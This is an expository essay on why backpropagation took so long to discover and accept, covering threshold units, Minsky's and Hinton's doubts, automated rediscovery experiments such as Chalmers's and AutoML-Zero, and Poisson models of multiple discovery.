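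A group at the Stanford Research Institute got stuck at the same point with a machine called Minos. One of its members, Nils Nilsson, wrote in 1965 that no efficient rules existed for training all the layers of such a machine. The group soon turned to the rival approach to artificial intelligence, in which researchers program computers to manipulate symbols according to explicit rules. The group's leader, Charles Rosen, told Olazaran that "everybody was aware of that problem", and J. K. Hawkins had described it in a 1961 review of the field.

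Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons*, the critical book that people sometimes blame for the decline of neural networks, appeared in 1969. That was too late to explain why these groups failed to train hidden layers, or why two of them had moved on by about 1966.

### The trouble with threshold units

All three groups probably missed backpropagation mainly because they built their networks from threshold units, which have no useful slope. Liu, who is still puzzled by the failure, ranks bad luck as the most likely cause, followed by how nerve cells were understood at the time.

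That picture goes back at least to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts based a model neuron on the "all-or-none" character of nervous activity. A nerve cell either fires a full spike or doesn't fire, so their model neuron was either on or off. But a cell that fires 20 times a second can signal something different from one that fires 10 times a second. A smooth unit can represent the rate of firing, even though each spike is all-or-none.

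Werbos made roughly this argument to Minsky in the early 1970s, when he needed a patron for his thesis. In the account Liu quotes, Werbos told Minsky he could train hidden layers if the units were smooth, and showed him recordings of cells firing in volleys. Minsky replied that "everybody knows a neuron is a 1-0 spike generator". He said that neither of them was a biologist, and that no one would believe them if they contradicted the biologists.

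Biology explains Widrow's use of thresholds less convincingly, since he said he was doing engineering and not trying to model nature. He had practical reasons to use them. He wanted machines that sorted patterns into categories, and Widrow and Lehr note that a threshold is easier to compute digitally than a smooth curve.

His earlier success may also have kept him from seeing the problem. In a single ADALINE, Widrow and Hoff could keep the threshold by measuring the error before applying it. This doesn't work for a hidden unit, because the next layer receives the unit's output after the threshold. Someone who starts with one layer can therefore get excellent results from gradient descent without having to give up thresholds.

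Liu points out that Rosenblatt's 1962 book covers units with continuous outputs and includes a convergence proof for some of them, so Widrow wasn't quite right when he later said that "no one knew anything about" smooth units at the time. Three chapters later, Rosenblatt went back to threshold units for his theorems about training hidden layers. The book also contains the idea of sending errors backward, but he did not combine it with smooth units.

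A later episode suggests that the threshold was the main remaining obstacle. In 1987 Widrow and his colleagues returned to the problem of training several layers of threshold units and developed a rule for it. The following year David Andes, at a US Navy laboratory, replaced the thresholds with smooth functions. According to Widrow and Lehr, Widrow's group then realised that the modified rule was mathematically equivalent to backpropagation. Backpropagation was already famous by then, so this doesn't show that Widrow would have found it in 1962 if he had used smooth units.

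### Local minima, slow computers and control theory

Werbos remembered Minsky worrying about his credibility, but Minsky gave technical reasons for his lack of interest when he spoke to Olazaran, probably in 1989. In the passage that Liu reproduces, he called Werbos's idea "certainly trivial" but impractical. He said that it typically took 100,000 repetitions, that it couldn't learn anything difficult, and that methods of this kind usually got stuck at a local minimum, a solution that no small change can improve. Both men were looking back almost two decades, and both reasons may have played a part.

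The figure of 100,000 was reasonable for some tasks. Rumelhart and colleagues' symmetry network needed 91,200 presentations. The claim that backpropagation couldn't learn anything difficult was much less accurate, since engineers now use it to train almost all neural networks.

Minsky had also had a bad experience with a similar method, which he had used in what Werbos called a "jitters" machine. According to a Werbos paper that Liu quotes, the machine worked by nudging and estimated only one derivative per cycle. Minsky's experience was therefore evidence against an extremely slow form of gradient descent.

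In the 1988 edition of *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert argued that backpropagation was just one way to calculate a gradient and did not get around the basic limits of hill-climbing, or improvement by small steps. They were right that calculating the gradient faster doesn't stop a network from getting stuck. But it takes experiments to find out how often networks get badly stuck, and few people had run any before the 1980s.

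Distrust of local minima can explain why people ignored backpropagation when they heard about it, but not why Widrow failed to find it. He had built his best-known work on gradient descent and was willing to use a MADALINE rule that could get stuck.

Minsky also suggested that computers in 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive. We can check this against simulations that Kesler ran on a Burroughs 220 and an IBM 704 by 1962. His networks with 20 hidden units and 50 connections per unit had 1,000 connections into the hidden layer. He averaged the results of ten such networks, each trained on up to 500 patterns, which comes to up to about five million signals along those connections.

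Rumelhart's group used backpropagation to train a network to tell whether two inputs differ, which took 558 sweeps through four patterns. Each pattern required about three multiplications for each of the network's seven adjustable numbers, so the training took roughly 47,000 multiplications, about a hundredth of Kesler's total. The symmetry task took about 4.7 million, nearly the same as Kesler's total. The comparison is rough because multiplying takes longer than adding, and Kesler's program may have skipped inactive connections. Even so, researchers in 1962 had enough computing power to show that backpropagation worked on small puzzles. The family-tree experiment would have been much harder, at about 280 million multiplications.

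Control theorists already had the backward calculation, so better contact between the fields might have helped network researchers find it sooner. Widrow's group had some contact with control engineering, since Widrow and Lehr list control problems among the early uses of ADALINEs. But the method needs derivatives, so a network researcher who found it would still have had to replace the threshold units.

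People who knew control theory could also miss the method's potential. Bryson's former student Yu-Chi Ho was among the instructors who refused Werbos's course paper. By Werbos's account, they were sceptical and told him to prove some theorems first. Werbos found it amusing that some people later credited "Bryson and Ho" with inventing backpropagation.

Chance is hard to rule out because so few groups were looking. If each of the three groups had a 10% chance of finding backpropagation in any given year, the chance that all three would fail for five years would be 0.9^15, or about one in five. The 10% is made up, but the calculation shows that a few years of failure don't need a special explanation. But it treats the groups as independent, and they all used threshold units. A shared assumption makes it much more likely that all the groups will fail together, so bad luck seems a weaker explanation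 than Liu suggests.

### How long did the search take?

The table shows the number of years from three possible starting points to five possible end points.

| Starting point | Amari, 1967 | Linnainmaa, 1970 | Werbos, about 1971 | Rumelhart, 1982 | *Nature* paper, 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCulloch and Pitts's model neuron, 1943 | 24 | 27 | 28 | 39 | 43 |
| Rosenblatt's perceptron, 1958 | 9 | 12 | 13 | 24 | 28 |
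| The delta rule and Kelley's gradient method, 1960 | 7 | 10 | 11 | 22 | 26 |

A search should be timed from when someone has posed the problem and the prerequisites exist. If we counted from the appearance of any necessary idea, we could start in 1676, when Leibniz wrote down the chain rule, and the search would last almost three centuries. In 1943 nobody was trying to train hidden layers. McCulloch and Pitts wanted to show that networks of simple units could carry out logical operations, and they chose the connections themselves. Rosenblatt (1958) complained that theorists of this kind asked how any physical system might perceive or remember, rather than how the brain actually does it.

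The year of the perceptron, 1958, is a better starting point because Rosenblatt had a network with a hidden layer and a way to train part of it. But a starting date between 1960 and 1962 fits the definition best. By 1960, engineers also had the delta rule, and control theorists had published a gradient method for problems with many stages. By 1962, Hawkins and Rosenblatt had both stated the hidden-layer problem in print.

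When the search ended depends on which parts of backpropagation we count. Amari may not have had the efficient calculation, and Linnainmaa wasn't looking for a way to train networks. If Werbos's memory is accurate, he had an efficient method for training hidden layers by about 1971, so Rumelhart was solving a problem Werbos had already solved.

The best estimate is therefore that the search for the first complete method took about ten years, from 1960–62 to about 1971. If Amari's method counts, the estimate is five to seven years. The 43-year figure instead covers the time from the first formal model neuron to a famous paper.

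Individual searches could be shorter. Rumelhart took about three years from the conference that got him interested in neural networks. Werbos also took about three years from his 1968 article on turning Freud's ideas into mathematics, though he had started thinking about the problem earlier.

But we would underestimate the difficulty if we looked only at people who succeeded. Rosenblatt's, Widrow's and Nilsson's groups each spent perhaps five years on networks without solving the problem. Werbos and Rumelhart spent a combined six years, which brings the total to 21 years of searching for two discoveries, or about one discovery for every ten years of work by a person or small group. This estimate is very rough because it leaves out Amari, Parker and LeCun, whose search times are unknown, and anyone who failed without leaving a record. It also assumes each group worked on the problem continuously.

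The number of researcher-years is unknown, because no source found so far gives the number of people who worked on training hidden layers in the 1960s. Calendar time probably exaggerates the effort, especially after 1966. Widrow and the Stanford Research Institute group had stopped working on the problem by then, so researchers did much less searching per year in the early 1970s than in the early 1960s.

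### From discovery to acceptance

About 15 years passed between Werbos's discovery and the *Nature* paper. During that time, the neural-network researcher Stephen Grossberg turned Werbos away, as Minsky had. He told Werbos that his method either had already been done or was wrong, according to the interview that Liu quotes. Grossberg had used S-shaped units in his own networks, so attachment to threshold units can't explain his answer.

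Olazaran argues that Werbos was too isolated to overcome this resistance. Rumelhart had collaborators and a book in progress, which must have helped. He also had experiments in which hidden units learned something useful. Widrow and Lehr give much of the credit to the clear framework in which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams presented their ideas. The effects of these advantages are difficult to separate because Rumelhart's group had all of them.

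Even that group took two or three years to accept backpropagation. Rumelhart told Hinton about it in 1982, and Hinton recalled arguing that it wouldn't work. He cited Rosenblatt's argument that identical hidden units would stay identical, a problem that random starting weights easily avoid. He then objected that the method would get stuck in local minima and so wasn't worth investigating.

Hinton tried backpropagation on one problem. He expected that a network that had partly lost what it learned, because it then learned something else, would relearn the original material unusually fast. His network didn't show this effect, but a Boltzmann machine, the rival method he preferred, later did. He concluded that backpropagation was not very interesting, an inference he later called "crazy".

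Rumelhart avoided backpropagation too. He and McClelland wanted a network to learn the past tenses of English verbs, and at first they thought it would need a hidden layer. Then they designed a more elaborate way to represent the input, which let them use only one layer of trained weights. This was a sensible way to finish the project, but it removed a good reason to test backpropagation.

Hinton changed his mind after more than a year of trying to improve Boltzmann machines, which also turned out to get stuck in local minima. He asked whether anyone in his research group would program backpropagation, but nobody wanted to. His students objected that real neurons send only bits, much as Minsky had told Werbos a decade earlier. Hinton wrote the program himself in a weekend.

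He almost gave up again after the first test, in which a network had to pass eight patterns through three hidden units. He expected the hidden units to use the eight possible combinations of on and off. When he didn't see that structure in the weights, he decided that backpropagation wasn't much good. Then he checked the error, which was zero. Smooth units can use values between on and off, so the network had found a solution he wasn't looking for.

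Getting networks with many layers to work well took longer still. They began a run of contest wins in 2009, 23 years after the *Nature* paper. About as much time had passed between the publication of the delta rule and Rumelhart's discovery of backpropagation.

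## Can an automated search find the same rules without human insight?

An automated search can measure how rare working rules are among the rules someone might try. A programmer defines a set of candidate rules, has a computer generate and test them, and counts how many work. We can't get this measurement from the history of backpropagation, because we know of about a dozen successes but not how many attempts failed. The search also doesn't require any knowledge of calculus, which Widrow, Werbos and Rumelhart all relied on.

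### Evolving the delta rule

In *The Evolution of Learning* (1990), Chalmers, the philosopher who also formalised the argument from evolution, used a genetic algorithm to search for a way to train a single layer. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates, copies the better ones more often, swaps parts between them and makes occasional random changes.

Each candidate was a formula for changing one weight. It could use four numbers available at the connection: the input a, the unit's output o, the right answer t and the current weight w. The formula multiplied each of these numbers and each of their six pairwise products by a coefficient, added the results, and multiplied the total by an overall scale. The delta rule is one of the candidates, with a coefficient of 2 for a × t, −2 for a × o, and 0 for everything else.

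Each coefficient could be 0, ±1, ±2 or ±4, which took three bits to encode. The scale took another five bits, so each rule was a string of 35 bits, and there are about 34 billion such strings.

Each run started with 40 random strings and lasted 1,000 generations. It used 20 of Chalmers's 30 tasks, all of which a single layer can learn, such as detecting whether the fifth input is on. To score a rule, the program gave a network random weights, trained it with the rule for ten sweeps through the examples, and measured how close its answers were to the correct ones. A score of 50 meant chance and 100 meant perfect.

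The random rules scored between 40 and 60. After 1,000 generations, the best rules from ten runs scored 92.3 on average.

| Final rule | Number of runs | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Delta rule | 2 | 98.0, 89.6 |
| Close variants of the delta rule | 2 | 98.3, 97.6 |
| One other rule, identical each time | 3 | 94.3, 93.2, 92.9 |
| Three further rules | 3 | 89.8, 89.8, 79.2 |

The delta rule's lower score came from a step size a quarter as large. Chalmers estimated that about 20% of all his runs found the delta rule.

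We can compare that with random guessing by counting the strings that encode the delta rule. The scale and the two nonzero coefficients can combine in 90 ways. Each of the other eight coefficients can be written as zero in two ways, which multiplies the count by 256 and gives 23,040 strings, or about one in 1.5 million. A run tests at most about 40,000 strings, so random guessing would find the delta rule in less than 3% of runs. Evolution therefore found it at least seven times as often as guessing would, but the rule wasn't very rare among the possible strings.

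The variant that scored 98.3 was Δw = 8(a − 0.5)(t − o). It also changes the weight of an input that is off, but in the opposite direction, much as ADALINE did by feeding in −1 for an off switch. Five of the ten final rules contain the factor (t − o), so they don't change the weights once the output is right. Like the engineers, the searches found a family of error-correcting rules more reliably than they found one formula.

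Three of the runs agreed on another rule, which keeps changing the weights of active inputs even when the answer is already right. It scored worse than a well-tuned delta rule. Separate searches can agree on a rule because it is easy to reach, even if a better one exists.

Chalmers also varied the number of tasks. When he used only one, the winning rules scored about 90 on that task but 53 on new ones, barely above chance. About ten tasks were enough to produce rules that worked almost as well on new tasks as on old ones.

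### Building programs from school mathematics

Thirty years later, researchers at Google attempted a much larger search. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) evolved whole programs instead of coefficients in a formula. Each program had a Setup part that prepared the memory, a Predict part that computed an answer, and a Learn part that adjusted the memory after receiving the right answer. The instructions came from a list of 65 operations that pupils typically learn by the end of high school, such as adding numbers, taking a sine or multiplying a vector by a matrix. The list left out derivatives, so a program that used gradients had to build them from other operations.

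The evolutionary search repeatedly discarded the oldest program in a population and copied the best of ten others picked at random. It usually changed the copy by adding or removing an instruction, rewriting one of the three parts, or altering a detail such as where an instruction stored its result.

Real and colleagues first measured how rare good programs were by generating programs at random. The task was to predict a weighted sum of eight inputs, such as the total price of a bag containing eight kinds of fruit. About one program in 10 million did better than a hand-written linear model trained by gradient descent. The researchers had made the search easier by allowing only the necessary operations and fixing the length of each part of the program; the Learn part, for example, had four instructions. Evolutionary search found acceptable programs five times as often as random search did.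 On some simple tasks, good programs were as rare as one in a trillion, and evolutionary search's advantage grew as they became rarer.

They then moved to data that a linear model can't fit. The task was to find a program that could match the answers of a "teacher" network with one hidden layer and random weights, and random search found none.

When evolution had only one teacher to match, it produced a program with that teacher's weights as constants. With 100 tasks, each from a different teacher, constant weights no longer worked, and evolution produced a Learn part that trained both layers by backpropagation. As in Chalmers's experiment, varied tasks favoured learning over a built-in answer.

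The evolved code trained the hidden layer correctly, which was historically the difficult part, but only approximated the easier rule for the output layer. Each hidden unit output its weighted sum if that was positive and 0 otherwise, so its slope was 1 when it was on and 0 when it was off. To train the hidden layer, the program multiplied the error by this slope, the unit's outgoing weight and the input, exactly as backpropagation requires. For the output layer, the ordinary delta rule would have multiplied the error by the hidden unit's actual output, but the program multiplied it by 1 or 0. A hidden unit with an output of 5 and one with an output of 0.1 therefore had their outgoing weights changed by the same amount.

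### A freer search takes another route

In these experiments, linear models came before backpropagation partly because Real and colleagues set the linear tasks first. In their next experiment, they restricted the search less. The programs started empty and could grow, and both Predict and Learn could use 58 operations. The tasks were to tell apart two kinds of object in small photographs, or two handwritten digits.

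This search ran on 10,000 processor cores. Real and colleagues give typical figures of 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second per core and five days per run, which works out to 9 to 43 trillion programs, including duplicates. In 13 of 20 runs, the result beat a hand-designed network with a hidden layer. On full-sized photographs, the best program was right 84.1% of the time, compared with 82.2% for the hand-designed network and 77.7% for a linear model.

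That program had no hidden layer. It made two noisy copies of the input, multiplied every number in one copy by every number in the other, and gave each product its own weight. It then changed each weight in proportion to the error times the product, and scaled the whole step to a standard size. Apart from the scaling, this is the delta rule with products of inputs instead of the inputs.

A single unit that also receives products of its inputs can solve some problems it couldn't solve from the inputs alone. For example, it can tell whether two inputs match by using a weight for each input and one for their product. The search had therefore found a way around the hidden-layer problem while keeping the simpler learning rule, so backpropagation wasn't inevitable even with trillions of programs to choose from.

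### How much did the designers supply?

Evolution had a lot of help in the experiment that did produce backpropagation. Learn had a fixed length of nine instructions and only eight operations to choose from, all of which appear in a network trained by gradient descent. One of the eight returns 1 for a positive number and 0 for a negative one, which is the derivative of the hidden units' activation function, so evolution only had to put it in the right place.

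We can estimate how much the shortlist helped. The tidied version of the evolved Learn part has eight instructions. A program that picks operations at random is (58/8)^8, or about 8 million, times as likely to produce a particular sequence of eight when it chooses from eight operations instead of 58. This somewhat overstates the advantage, because a longer list also offers other ways to do the same job. But it shows why we can't combine the two experiments and conclude that backpropagation emerged from the full list of school mathematics. The paper's abstract mentions the rediscovery but not the shortlist, so a reader could easily make that mistake.

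Chalmers acknowledged the same problem, writing that it was "not, of course, entirely coincidental" that his encoding could express the delta rule. He also thought that evolving backpropagation would take either a very complex encoding or a simple one rigged in advance to allow it; the shortlist is close to the second kind.

Real and colleagues acknowledge that their system still contains human bias. Its programs handle one example at a time and can't use loops, so evolution has to discover every layer of a network separately. The search found a formula for training one hidden layer, which is closer to what Amari may have had in 1967 than to Linnainmaa's general method.

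The designers of both experiments also defined the problem for the search. They decided that there would be examples with right answers, that a rule could use those answers, and that the search would compare rules by how well they learned. People who discovered the rules without a search had to work all this out themselves.

Both teams varied the number of tasks and found that it mattered a great deal. Real and colleagues also removed parts of their search method and found that each part had helped. A more informative test, which no source found so far reports, would repeat the backpropagation experiment with increasingly long lists of operations and record how quickly the success rate falls.

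### Rules that people hadn't already found

Later searches have mostly looked for new rules. Many concern reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards instead of right answers. In 2020, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* introduced a search for an entire update rule, including what the program should predict and how it should learn from the predictions.

Two years later, *Discovered Policy Optimisation* still described searches with minimal prior structure as unsuccessful. Its own search looked for one adjustable function within a known mathematical framework. The researchers then studied the function it found and used what they learned to write a compact formula.

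In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025), Oh, Farquhar and colleagues at DeepMind returned to the more ambitious goal of having the search also determine what to predict. Some of the resulting predictions concerned large rewards in the near future, and others concerned how random the program's own future choices would be. The researchers suggest that automated methods may come to lead the design of reinforcement learning algorithms.

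This is better evidence than a rediscovery would be that a search can produce something its designers didn't already have in mind. But it doesn't show how rare backpropagation is, because backpropagation already trains the neural networks these systems use. It's also hard to know which kind of search is responsible for the results. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a "severe lack of comparison" between the methods.

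Some searches now use a language model to propose changes to a program. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* describes how DeepMind used one such system, AlphaEvolve, to find a new variant of a learning method for games with hidden information. These proposals are much better informed than random edits, because language models are trained on text that includes earlier work on algorithms. Researchers who want to test whether a model could have invented a known method therefore have to remove its knowledge of that method first.

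### Making a language model forget

*Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposed testing scientific discovery by removing a result from a model, then seeing whether the model can derive it again. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, tried this with 20 classic computer science algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network. None was a learning rule for neural networks, but the results show what such a test can measure.

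The researchers trained three fairly small models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, to stop outputting information about one algorithm at a time. They then gave each one programming problems with time limits chosen to require that algorithm. The model could run its code, and after a failed submission, a copy of the model generated criticism for it to use. Each model had 128 attempts per algorithm.

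Without hints, the models together recovered 11 of the 20 algorithms. When Zhao and colleagues explained the steps in plain language, two of the models recovered all 20 at least once. The models could therefore usually write the program once someone gave them the idea.

One of the nine was Moore's voting method, which finds the item that makes up more than half of a list. It keeps one candidate and a counter, adds 1 when the next item matches the candidate, subtracts 1 when it doesn't, and picks a new candidate when the counter reaches 0. Zhao and colleagues rank it among the easier algorithms, but the models failed all 384 attempts to find it without hints. A short idea can still be hard to think of, which also matters for a learning rule that fits on one line.

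More persistence had a limited benefit. For one model, the self-criticism raised the average success rate from 20.5% to 30.1% because the model more often found algorithms it could already find, but it recovered ten algorithms with or without the self-criticism.

In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues left the models' knowledge intact and only stopped them from writing an algorithm's name. Average success fell by 23 percentage points across four models, including two with around 30 billion parameters. This suggests the models had been recalling some of their solutions rather than working them out.

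The forgetting is difficult to control. If some knowledge remains, recovery looks too easy, so Zhao and colleagues treat their results as an approximate upper limit on the models' ability to invent. But forgetting can also damage other abilities, which makes recovery look too hard. After one model forgot how to reverse the Burrows-Wheeler transform, a step used in text compression, its score on a mathematics contest dropped from 82% to 46%. Its failure to recover that algorithm is therefore weak evidence that the algorithm is hard to invent. The models were also small by current standards, so larger ones might do better.

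The problems also contained hints. In one, the model had to invent a shortest-route method whose running time stayed within a stated limit as the network grew. The model could infer from the limit that such a method exists, much as a colleague's challenge pointed Griewank towards the reverse mode.

This test would be especially hard to run on backpropagation because so many fields have their own version of it. If researchers removed backpropagation from a model but left in the adjoint method from control theory, the model would only need to translate that method, as Dreyfus did in 1990. Researchers would also have to remove the adjoint method, the reverse mode and Linnainmaa's error analysis, and probably much of the model's information about training networks. Training a new model only on text from before 1960 would avoid having to remove anything, but there is far less of that text, so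 the model might fail simply because it had learned too little.

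## What does repeated discovery show about how hard a discovery was?

When several people independently make the same discovery, it may have been easy for anyone with the right background, or it may have been hard and a few lucky people succeeded while many others failed. To judge difficulty from the successes alone, we need to know how often even a hard discovery would happen twice.

### Inevitable discoveries

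In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published "Are Inventions Inevitable?", which listed about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Robert Merton (1963) wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that sociologists had come to accept that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers have turned their attention to the problem. Scientists who never meet still respond to many of the same social and intellectual forces.

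Merton added that people kept rediscovering this idea too. He listed Friedrich Engels, Albert Einstein and the editorial writers of the London *Times* among those who had stated it. But educated Europeans read many of the same books and newspapers, so we can't tell how many of them thought of it unaided.

He had gone further in a 1961 paper, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, where he proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need special explanation. Henry Cavendish, for example, made many discoveries that remained unknown after his death, and other scientists later made them independently.

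Merton's proposal is hard to test because, when only one person makes a discovery, Merton's supporters can always reply that others were on their way to it and stopped when they read about it. A fair test needs groups of researchers who can't read each other's work, and wars have created a few. The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews the research on them. During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late. Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger compared the titles of papers from the two sides and found that their topics drifted further apart with each year of the war.

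The Cold War lasted longer. Soviet mathematicians built whole subfields in which Americans did comparatively little. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on a problem for 20 years, and no one he asked in America could help. When the Iron Curtain fell, he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on problems like it.

So mathematicians with similar training can go decades without independently finding each other's results. Merton could answer that his second condition was not met, since few Americans were paying attention to those subfields. That defence is reasonable, but it makes a discovery's inevitability depend heavily on how many people are looking, and we don't know that number for learning rules.

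### Discoveries as luck

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested comparing the lists of multiple discoveries with a Poisson distribution, which describes how many times something happens when it occurs at random around a fixed average. If 1,000 possible discoveries average one discoverer each, we should expect 368 to have no discoverer, 368 to have one, 184 to have two, 61 to have three, and 19 to have four or more.

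In *Select Publication Abstracts*, the psychologist Dean Simonton reports finding in 1978 that the Poisson distribution accounts for almost all the variation in the lists by Merton and by Ogburn and Thomas. The distribution can be fitted without a count of the discoveries that no one made, because the ratio of triple to double discoveries should be m/3, where m is the average number of discoverers. A list with three doubles for every triple therefore implies an m of 1.

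If m were 1, nobody would make 37% of the available discoveries. Simonton concluded that a large proportion of possible discoveries fail completely, and that scientific progress is largely not determined in advance. The following year, he used data on 579 multiple discoveries and 789 scientists and inventors to compare chance, genius and the zeitgeist (the intellectual climate) as explanations. Chance did best, followed by the zeitgeist. In a 2004 book, he combined the explanations but still put chance first. In his account, researchers make new combinations of ideas more or less at random, and logic, talent and the intellectual climate help or constrain them.

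The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) uses Simonton's work to argue nearly the opposite. Kelly reasons that if inventions are bound to happen, the inventors should look interchangeable, and that is what Simonton found. On this view, if history ran again, the same inventions would appear in much the same order. But interchangeable people can be part of a process whose result is far from certain, such as a lottery that any ticket holder might win but whose jackpot goes unwon in some weeks.

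Simonton's estimate of the failures is also much less secure than his fit to the successes. The lists contain only things that at least two people discovered, so his estimate of how many nobody discovered depends entirely on assuming that one curve describes all possible discoveries. Suppose there were another 1,000 possible discoveries with an average of 0.001 discoverers each. They would add almost no doubles or triples to any list, so the fit would look just as good, but about 999 of them would have no discoverer. A good fit to the known multiples therefore doesn't show whether a particular discovery belonged to the hard group.

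### Did they find the same thing?

Typical lists of multiple discoveries include the light bulb, which several countries claim, and the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray applied for patents at almost the same time. The economist Jacob Schmookler objected that such labels often name a class of inventions rather than a single one. Two people who each make an electric lamp have solved the same problem, but perhaps with different filaments and different amounts of difficulty. A list that uses more general labels will count more people as discoverers of the same thing.

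Don Patinkin, who wrote on the history of economics, counted someone as a discoverer only if the idea was part of the central message of their work. Mentioning it in a side remark isn't enough, because a writer who doesn't notice what an idea is good for hasn't fully discovered it.

Seppo Linnainmaa would fail Patinkin's test as a discoverer of an efficient way to compute gradients, because his message was about rounding errors. Henry Kelley's was about flight paths, and David Rumelhart's was about learning. Under a strict reading of the test, then, backpropagation was not repeatedly discovered across those fields. That seems defensible for judging credit, but it is too strict for judging difficulty, since Linnainmaa had to think of the backward calculation whatever he wanted it for. The test does help in judging one part of the difficulty, noticing that the calculation could train a network.

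A discovery can also be defined too broadly. If it is defined as "a way to train a network with hidden layers", it includes the work of Alexey Ivakhnenko, whose networks, according to Schmidhuber, grew one layer at a time from 1965 onwards and learned by regression. Ivakhnenko solved a problem that Rosenblatt and Widrow could not, but he did it without backpropagation. His work is therefore evidence that the problem had more than one solution, not that backpropagation was easy to find.

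### How often do researchers duplicate each other?

Lists of famous multiple discoveries show only that independent discovery is possible. Several researchers have tried to measure how common it is by starting from all the work in a field, and Clancy compares their results.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Share with a second discoverer |
|---|---|---|
| Hagstrom, 1974 | 1,947 academics' reports about their current project | about 2.5% |
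| Hill and Stein, 2020 | protein structures, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
| Painter and colleagues, 2020 | new technical terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | at most 5.6% |
| Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds, 2020 | disputes over who invented first at the US patent office | about 0.02% |

In 1966, Warren Hagstrom asked scientists and mathematicians whether anyone had published their results before they could. Most said this had happened at least once, but only 1.2% said it had already happened with their current project. Clancy doubles this figure, assuming that the average project was half finished.

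Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein had better data. Structural biologists normally deposit each protein structure in a shared database, where it stays confidential until they publish it. Hill and Stein could therefore see when two teams had been working on the same or closely related proteins, even if only one team became known for the work.

The figure for new terms is probably too high, because it includes authors who used the same new word in two of their own papers. Even if all 1,329 patent disputes involved a genuine duplicate, the rate for patents would be about a hundredth of the rate for papers. Patents may describe more specific things, or most duplicates may never reach a formal dispute.

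Clancy calculates from a rate of 2–3% a year that if one researcher dropped an idea, there would be a 54–67% chance that nobody else published it in the next 20 years. He warns that this calculation treats all ideas alike, and he thinks independent discovery is more common for ideas whose importance people can see in advance.

By a generous count, 11 more people or groups arrived at some version of backpropagation's backward calculation in the 27 years after Kelley's 1960 paper, or about 0.4 a year. That is more than ten times the typical rate, but partly because we chose a method already famous for having many discoverers.

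### A simple model

We can quantify the evidence with a simple model, meant as an illustration and not as an estimate for any real discovery. Suppose independent discoveries occur at random, and we expect m of them over the period in question. By the Poisson distribution, the chance that nobody makes the discovery is e^(−m), and the chance that exactly one person does is m × e^(−m).

We should leave out the cases in which nobody makes the discovery, because then there would be nothing to ask about. Among the remaining cases, the chance of two or more discoverers is

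P = 1 − m / (e^m − 1)

| Expected discoveries, m | Chance that nobody makes it | Chance of a second discoverer, given a first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 5% |
| 1 | 37% | 42% |
| 3 | 5% | 84% |

Suppose a discovery was either hard, with m at 0.01, or easy, with m at 3. A second discoverer turns up 84% of the time if it was easy and 0.5% of the time if it was hard, so seeing one favours the easy hypothesis by about 170 to 1. Someone who began by thinking the hard hypothesis 100 times as likely should end up thinking the easy one somewhat more likely. With a third discoverer, the evidence would favour the easy hypothesis by about 36,000 to 1.

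A second discoverer is much less useful for distinguishing an m of 3 from an m of 1, because it favours 3 by only 2 to 1. Repeated discovery is therefore good evidence that a discovery wasn't extremely hard, but weak evidence about smaller differences in difficulty.

Also, m measures the whole community's chances, not one person's. An m of 3 could mean that six people each had an even chance, or that 300 people each had a 1% chance. Most of us would call the discovery easy in the first case and hard in the second, but both would produce duplicates.

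The search for a way to train hidden layers may have been somewhere in between. At a very rough rate of one discovery for every ten years of work by a person or small group, three groups working for ten years would have an m of 3. Yet any one of those groups would still have about a 61% chance of finding nothing in five years. So Rosenblatt and Widrow could have failed even if the field as a whole was likely to make the discovery more than once.

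### What weakens the evidence

The ratio of 170 to 1 assumes that the discoverers were independent, and it falls quickly if they might not have been. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the second discoverer got the idea from the first through unrecorded contact, such as a lecture or a conversation with a mutual friend. If the discovery was hard, the chance of an apparent second discovery rises from 0.5% to about 10.4%, nearly all of it from unrecorded contact. If it was easy, the chance is about 86%. The ratio drops to about 8 to 1. Even a 1% chance of contact brings the ratio below 60 to 1.

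Hidden contact can help someone discover a method without passing on the method itself. Werbos already had his technique when he heard the rumour about it at a party. Anyone else there would have learned that such a technique existed, which is a large hint for someone who had assumed it couldn't.

Shared education also limits what repeated discovery can show about difficulty. Every known discoverer of backpropagation had learned calculus, and most had studied a good deal of mathematics beyond it. This doesn't mean that any of them copied the idea, but their successes show only how hard the last step was for people who already had the earlier ones. If the hard part of a discovery lies in that shared background, counting the people who took the last step won't reveal it.

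Fame has the opposite effect because it prevents duplicates. People who could rediscover a famous method usually learn about it first. Clancy describes a study which found that later applications overlapping with pending ones fell by 5–15% after the US patent office began publishing applications at 18 months instead of when it granted the patent. Other duplicates remain unknown because they are in an unpublished thesis or a language that few historians of the subject read. Simonton thought that the lists might miss a great many, especially those with only a few discoverers.

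The duplicates we know of are still evidence when others are missing from the record, but a lone known discoverer becomes much less informative. If the record included every duplicate, a discovery with an m of 3 would have only one known discoverer 16% of the time. If nine out of ten duplicates were missing, it would have only one 81% of the time, and we could then hardly distinguish it from a discovery with an m of 0.01.

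Backpropagation is an unusually good case for this question because it was obscure for so long. Linnainmaa's and Werbos's work did little to stop other people from looking for it. The record of rediscovery is much less useful after the 1986 *Nature* paper made the method widely known.

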